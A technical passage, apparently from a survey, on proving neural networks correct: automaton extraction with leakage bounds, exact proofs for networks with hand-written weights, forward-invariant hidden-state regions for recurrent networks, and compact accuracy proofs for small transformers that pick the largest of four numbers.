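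Most of the difficulty is therefore in the assumption, which covers as many runs as the conclusion. The evidence for it is that the graphs stopped changing as the sample grew. For binary addition, the graph did not change after the 4th of 100 runs. For decimal multiplication, it did not settle until the 1,870th of 2,000 runs, leaving 130 runs as evidence of stability.

A long stable period can be misleading, as the toy network with the shrinking number shows. With ε = 0.1, metric extraction from short words gives a graph with two states, Even and Odd, and no word of up to 35 letters conflicts with it.

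Argmax readout needs bounded leakage. Suppose the extracted automaton is in state q. The ideal hidden vector has a 1 in position q and 0s elsewhere, and the leakage is the sum of the absolute differences between the real vector and this ideal one. The assumption has three quantities:

- ε, a limit on the leakage at every step of every valid run;
- ρ, a limit on the rounding error in each score;
- μ, the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other action when the hidden vector is ideal.

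The network and the automaton choose the same actions if μ > ε + 2ρ. All the entries in the scoring matrices lie between 0 and 1, so leakage can reduce the lead by at most ε. Rounding can lower the correct action's score by up to ρ and raise a competing action's score by the same amount.

After the extra training, μ is almost exactly 1 for the binary arithmetic controllers. They can therefore tolerate a leakage of nearly 1, which means that almost half of the probability can be in the wrong states. It still has to be proved that leakage stays below this limit for runs of any length. The sharp distributions alone do not prove this, because in exact arithmetic each step can add up to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to the leakage. The simplest worst-case bound therefore reaches 1 after about 4 million steps, while adding two 5,000-digit numbers can take 50 million steps.

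Leakage need not build up this way. When a symbol sends several states to the same next state, probability that had leaked between them ends up in that one state. A full proof would have to show that this happens often enough on every valid run. Papazov and colleagues support both assumptions with tests but do not claim to have proved either.

### Networks with written weights

The proofs by Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply directly to the networks that run, with no assumption about stability. Given a plain-language description of each task, a language model wrote a program that sets every weight, so the networks did not learn from data. The weights are mostly small whole numbers or short binary fractions, which makes the proofs much easier.

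A program can analyse such a network in exact integers, but the deployed network uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. This format represents every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216 exactly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore bound the sums in each unit by adding the absolute values of all its terms, including the constant, measured in multiples of the smallest fraction in use. If this total never exceeds 2^24, every partial sum is exact in whatever order the hardware adds the terms, so the 32-bit network computes the same function as the integer one. The largest total is 10 for the gene finder and 44,405 for the checksum network.

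Trained weights rarely meet this condition. In 32-bit format, even a weight of 0.1 is stored as 13,421,773 divided by 2^27, and two terms of that size exceed the limit. Some written networks fail it too. For one that reads Roman numerals and uses weights such as 0.01, Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead show that the total error is at most 0.0088. The error would have to reach 0.5 to change the answer.

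The gene finder reads DNA in groups of three letters, with 64 possible groups. Its proof has three parts. The first confirms that the network's first layer recognises each group. The second is the search that found the three reachable states, which checks all 64 groups from each state, or 192 transitions, and so covers DNA of any length. The third confirms that the output is correct for each of the 192 combinations of state and group. The three states describe only two situations, inside a gene and outside one, so two of them are equivalent and the minimal automaton has two states.

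The card-number checksum doubles every second digit, adds the digits of any two-digit result, and accepts if the total is divisible by 10. Each of the 16 digits contributes between 0 and 9, so the total has 145 possible values, from 0 to 144. The written network's hidden units depend on the digits only through this total. A program can therefore cover all 10^16 numbers by going through the digits one by one and keeping only the totals reached so far, which takes at most 145 × 10 × 16 = 23,200 steps. In a network with unrelated weights for each digit, nearly every card number could produce different intermediate values, and the same method would save little.

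Training did not produce a comparable network to certify. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained the checksum architecture on 10.24 million examples with several settings, but its accuracy stayed between 49.3% and 51.0%, and guessing gives 50%. The short proof is therefore evidence about networks designed to be checkable, and provides little evidence about how hard it would be to certify a trained one.

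Of the 15 written networks, 12 have a proof of exactness on a stated set of inputs. One of these, which computes the day of the week, first had to be corrected because it contained a 4 instead of a 5 and was a day off on every date. Another network, which finds shortest paths in graphs, passed every test on graphs with up to 200 nodes, but the proof shows that it is exact only for distances up to 4,096. Runs on longer paths failed exactly where the proof predicted.

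Bhattacharjee and colleagues also changed single weights and compared the certificates with random testing. Tests on 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network inexact, while the certificates classified every change correctly. None of their certified networks is a transformer.

### Sets that the hidden state never leaves

For trained recurrent networks, one way to cover words of any length is to find a region that the hidden vector cannot leave. Bugaud, in *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, a paper listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, studies networks with the update

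h_{t+1} = tanh(W h_t + u_x),

where u_x is a vector that depends on the letter x, and tanh squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. A set of hidden vectors is forward-invariant if every letter maps the set into itself. If the network also accepts everywhere in the set by a clear margin, it will accept every continuation of any word that leads there.

For example, take a network with one hidden number h, which starts at 0. The letter 0 replaces h with tanh(2h), and the letter 1 replaces it with tanh(2h + 3). The network accepts if h is above ½. The first 1 takes h to about 0.995. The interval from 0.9 to 1 is forward-invariant, because the letter 0 maps it to values between 0.946 and 0.965, and the letter 1 maps it to values between 0.999 and 1. The stored value therefore doesn't fade as it does in the earlier toy network, and the network accepts every word that contains a 1.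 On words without a 1, h stays at 0 and the network rejects, which completes the proof that it accepts exactly the words that contain a 1.

This kind of certificate suits only some languages. Bugaud proves that the minimal automaton must have an accepting state that every letter leaves unchanged, called an absorbing state. "Contains a 1" has such a state, since nothing can undo an earlier 1. Three simple kinds of language do not:

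- languages that count modulo a number, such as the words with an even number of 1s;
- languages that depend on the last few letters, such as the words ending in 1;
- alternating patterns, such as 0101.

In each of these, adding a letter can turn an accepted word into a rejected one, so no region can be both permanent and accepting. The same is true of the language of words that contain no 1. A language can therefore qualify even when its complement does not.

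The restriction comes from using a single accepting region. An inductive invariant can certify a parity network because it uses separate sets for Even and Odd. Bugaud's training results also suggest that recurrent networks can learn the excluded languages. Networks trained with the method designed for these certificates succeeded on those languages in at most 7% of cases, compared with 63% to 100% for a baseline.

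Bugaud describes two ways to find a certificate. One is to enclose the hidden vectors in a box, with an interval for each coordinate, and recompute the box until it stops changing, which took about 14 rounds. The other is to find a quadratic function of the hidden vector that shrinks under every letter, so no sequence of letters can drive the vector out of the region. This method verified 109 of 110 models with H (apparently the number of hidden units) up to 70. Training succeeded in all 350 runs on 42 patterns with an absorbing accepting state. No one has yet proved that every such language has a certifiable network.

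### Proofs of accuracy for transformers

Most trained transformers make some mistakes, so proving that one is exact on all inputs may be unrealistic. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove lower bounds on accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to report the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs are few enough to test exhaustively, and the transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

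The shorter proofs rely on understanding how the transformers work. Each transformer has one attention layer, which takes a weighted average over the four positions. Gross and colleagues studied the weights and found that a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The largest number therefore dominates the average, and the layer copies it to the output.

They turned this description into 102 proof strategies, each of which computes a valid bound for any transformer of this design. One strategy tries every input. Another uses the averaging in attention, so that if the network is correct on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the mixtures of them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. The other 100 strategies need even less computation. They treat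 parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for how the parts combine. The table gives averages over the 151 transformers.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations, about | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Simpler inputs only | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Parts treated separately, with better averaging | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Parts treated separately, without it | 2^21 | 34.9% |

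Checking only the simpler inputs cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. Cutting the work by a further factor of 16 lowers the proved accuracy by another 25 points.

The averaging trick in the third row tightens some worst-case bounds. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, which gives a lower bound of −10. Moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the worst case removes this error.

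Unlike a PAC guarantee, the 95.3% bound involves no sampling and is certain to hold, provided the proof is correct and accounts for rounding. But it leaves about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee, although the average transformer is wrong on only about 13,000. It also covers only inputs of exactly four numbers, while an inductive invariant for a recurrent network covers all lengths.

Gross and colleagues found that the tightness of the bound depends on how well the description fits the network. One simplification replaces the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was generally tighter for transformers closer to this pattern. Fit matters even more for extracted automata, because any mismatch rules out a proof that the automaton and the network are equal.

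Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross later used this approach on networks that had learned to combine two elements of a finite group, such as two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took about a third of the time needed to try every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks. Earlier explanations of how such networks work were too incomplete to give a useful bound on accuracy.

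### Explanations that fall short of proof

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues report is what they call structureless noise, the small irregular numbers left in each weight matrix after they subtracted the pattern they understood. These numbers mostly cancel when the matrices are multiplied, but a proof that does not carry out the full multiplication has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short reason why the noise cancels, in which case no short proof exists either.

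The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI and funded this work, has proposed accepting a weaker kind of argument. Gross and colleagues cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published in 2022. It starts from the idea that it is reasonable to treat two quantities as independent until someone shows they are related, and to revise the estimate then. Suppose 10,000 errors each have size 0.01. In the worst case they add up to 100, but if their signs are independent, the total is typically about 1. The second estimate could explain why a network works, but it isn't a proof.

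Such an argument can also cover rare failures that sampling would miss. The earlier estimate for the toy network, at most about two errors in a billion random words, came from its update rule and the independence of the letters, without any testing. Presuming independence is riskier in a trained network, because training shapes all the weights together and may create unnoticed connections. Even a correct estimate would, like a PAC guarantee, apply to typical inputs and not to deliberately chosen ones.
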